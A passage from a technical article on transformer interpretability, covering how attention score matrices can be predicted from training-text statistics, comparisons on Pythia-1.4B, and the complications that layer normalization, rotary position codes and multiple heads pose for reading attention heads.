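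The test also removes one connection at a time, so if either of two connections would be enough for a prediction, each looks unimportant while the other is present. A connection that the model never uses on the training text could still affect a prediction on unusual text, so "interference" describes its role on a particular kind of data.

### Predicting the weights from the training text

Some of the structure in a language model's score tables follows from simple statistics of its training text. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for the weights early in training. The transformers are attention-only, with one merged score matrix per layer, skip connections and relative position codes. The input vectors are one-hot, so each score matrix is already a token–token table.

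The method keeps only the leading term of each gradient, which is the largest term when training starts from very small weights. After s steps with learning rate η, each set of weights is roughly a fixed table of statistics multiplied by sη for the output weights, (sη)²/2 for the value weights and (sη)⁴/8 for the score matrices. The output weights develop first and the attention scores last, as with induction heads.

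Three statistics determine these tables. The first measures how often one token directly follows another. The second compares tokens by what comes before them, so it links words with similar roles, such as "happy" and "sad". The third records which tokens tend to appear earlier in the same text, so it links "fish" with "pond". The predicted score matrix combines all three. A key scores highly for a query if, according to these statistics, it helps predict the token after the query.

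The prediction is the same for every layer, so a block of related words in an early checkpoint may reflect the text as a whole rather than a function specific to that head.

The experiments provide better support than the theorem. The theorem's error bound for the score matrix includes the sequence length as a factor and exceeds the leading term at the learning rates the theorem covers. But when Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on simple children's stories with a 3,000-word vocabulary, the cosine similarity between the learned and predicted score matrices stayed above 0.999 for 100 epochs. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity for every weight matrix stayed at 0.9 or above for 30 epochs and above 0.7 for 100, by which point the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. The similarity at the lower rate was high partly because little training had taken place.

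Im and colleagues also tested Pythia-1.4B, a model about ten times the size of GPT-2 small. They averaged the score matrices of all heads in each layer and converted the averages to token–token tables. Early in training, these tables agreed strongly with the prediction in every layer except the first. The agreement later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. Heads in the middle of the model diverged from one another sooner than heads elsewhere.

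This comparison is less direct than the one for the small model because Im and colleagues compared covariance matrices, not the tables themselves. If T is a table, a matrix such as TTᵀ records which rows resemble each other but not which columns they select. Two heads could pair the same groups of queries with entirely different keys and still have the same covariance matrix. The cosine similarity between two covariance matrices is also never negative, so unrelated tables can have a similarity well above zero. The agreement in Pythia shows that the model groups tokens roughly as predicted, but is weaker evidence about where the model's heads attend.

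### Normalization, rotary codes and many heads

The Anthropic researchers built their small model without layer normalization so that each connection would be a fixed product of weights. GPT-2 does not have this property. Before each attention layer it replaces the input z with

Az/s(z) + b,

where A subtracts the mean entry and applies learned scaling factors, s(z) is the standard deviation of the entries of z, and b is a learned vector. The score then becomes

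zᵀAᵀWAz'/(s(z)s(z')) + zᵀAᵀWb/s(z) + terms that do not depend on the key.

The last terms add the same amount to every key's score, so they don't change the softmax. One can absorb A into the score matrix, and the middle term gives each key a bonus that is the same for every query. The division by s(z) is harder to handle because it can change the ranking of the keys. For example, if one key has a score of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and another has a score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, their scores after the division are 2 and 2.5. For GPT-2's head 1.5, one can calculate s(z) for each token in advance, provided that position and context don't matter. In later layers, s(z) depends on everything the earlier layers have added, so no single table gives the scores for all texts.

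Rotary position codes are a different obstacle because they make the score matrix depend on the distance between key and query. Merullo and colleagues state that their method cannot compute connections into queries or keys in models with such codes. Franco and colleagues added rotary codes to their toy model and examined the score matrix for distance zero. Its singular vectors still aligned with the features of interest, including a pair whose target score varied with distance.

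The toy model's features also separated by how much they depended on position. Rotary codes turn some coordinates quickly and others slowly as the distance grows. Features whose scores should not depend on distance moved into the slow coordinates, and the distance-dependent pair moved into coordinates that turned at the right speed. The longest distance was only 15 positions, and the slowest coordinates kept 93% of their score at that distance. In long texts, the matrix for distance zero could be much less representative.

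An accurate reading of one head may still cover only part of a mechanism. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary experiments on an 18-layer transformer. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could use a weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. Features that covered two layers also gave a more compact description than separate features for each layer.

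These substitutes take the attention patterns from the original model, so they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem. They have begun to train separate query and key features for each head and to compute the head's attention scores only from matching pairs. Singular vectors also come in matching pairs, but a head can have no more pairs than it has dimensions, and the vectors must be orthogonal. Learned features have neither restriction, but finding them requires activations from text.
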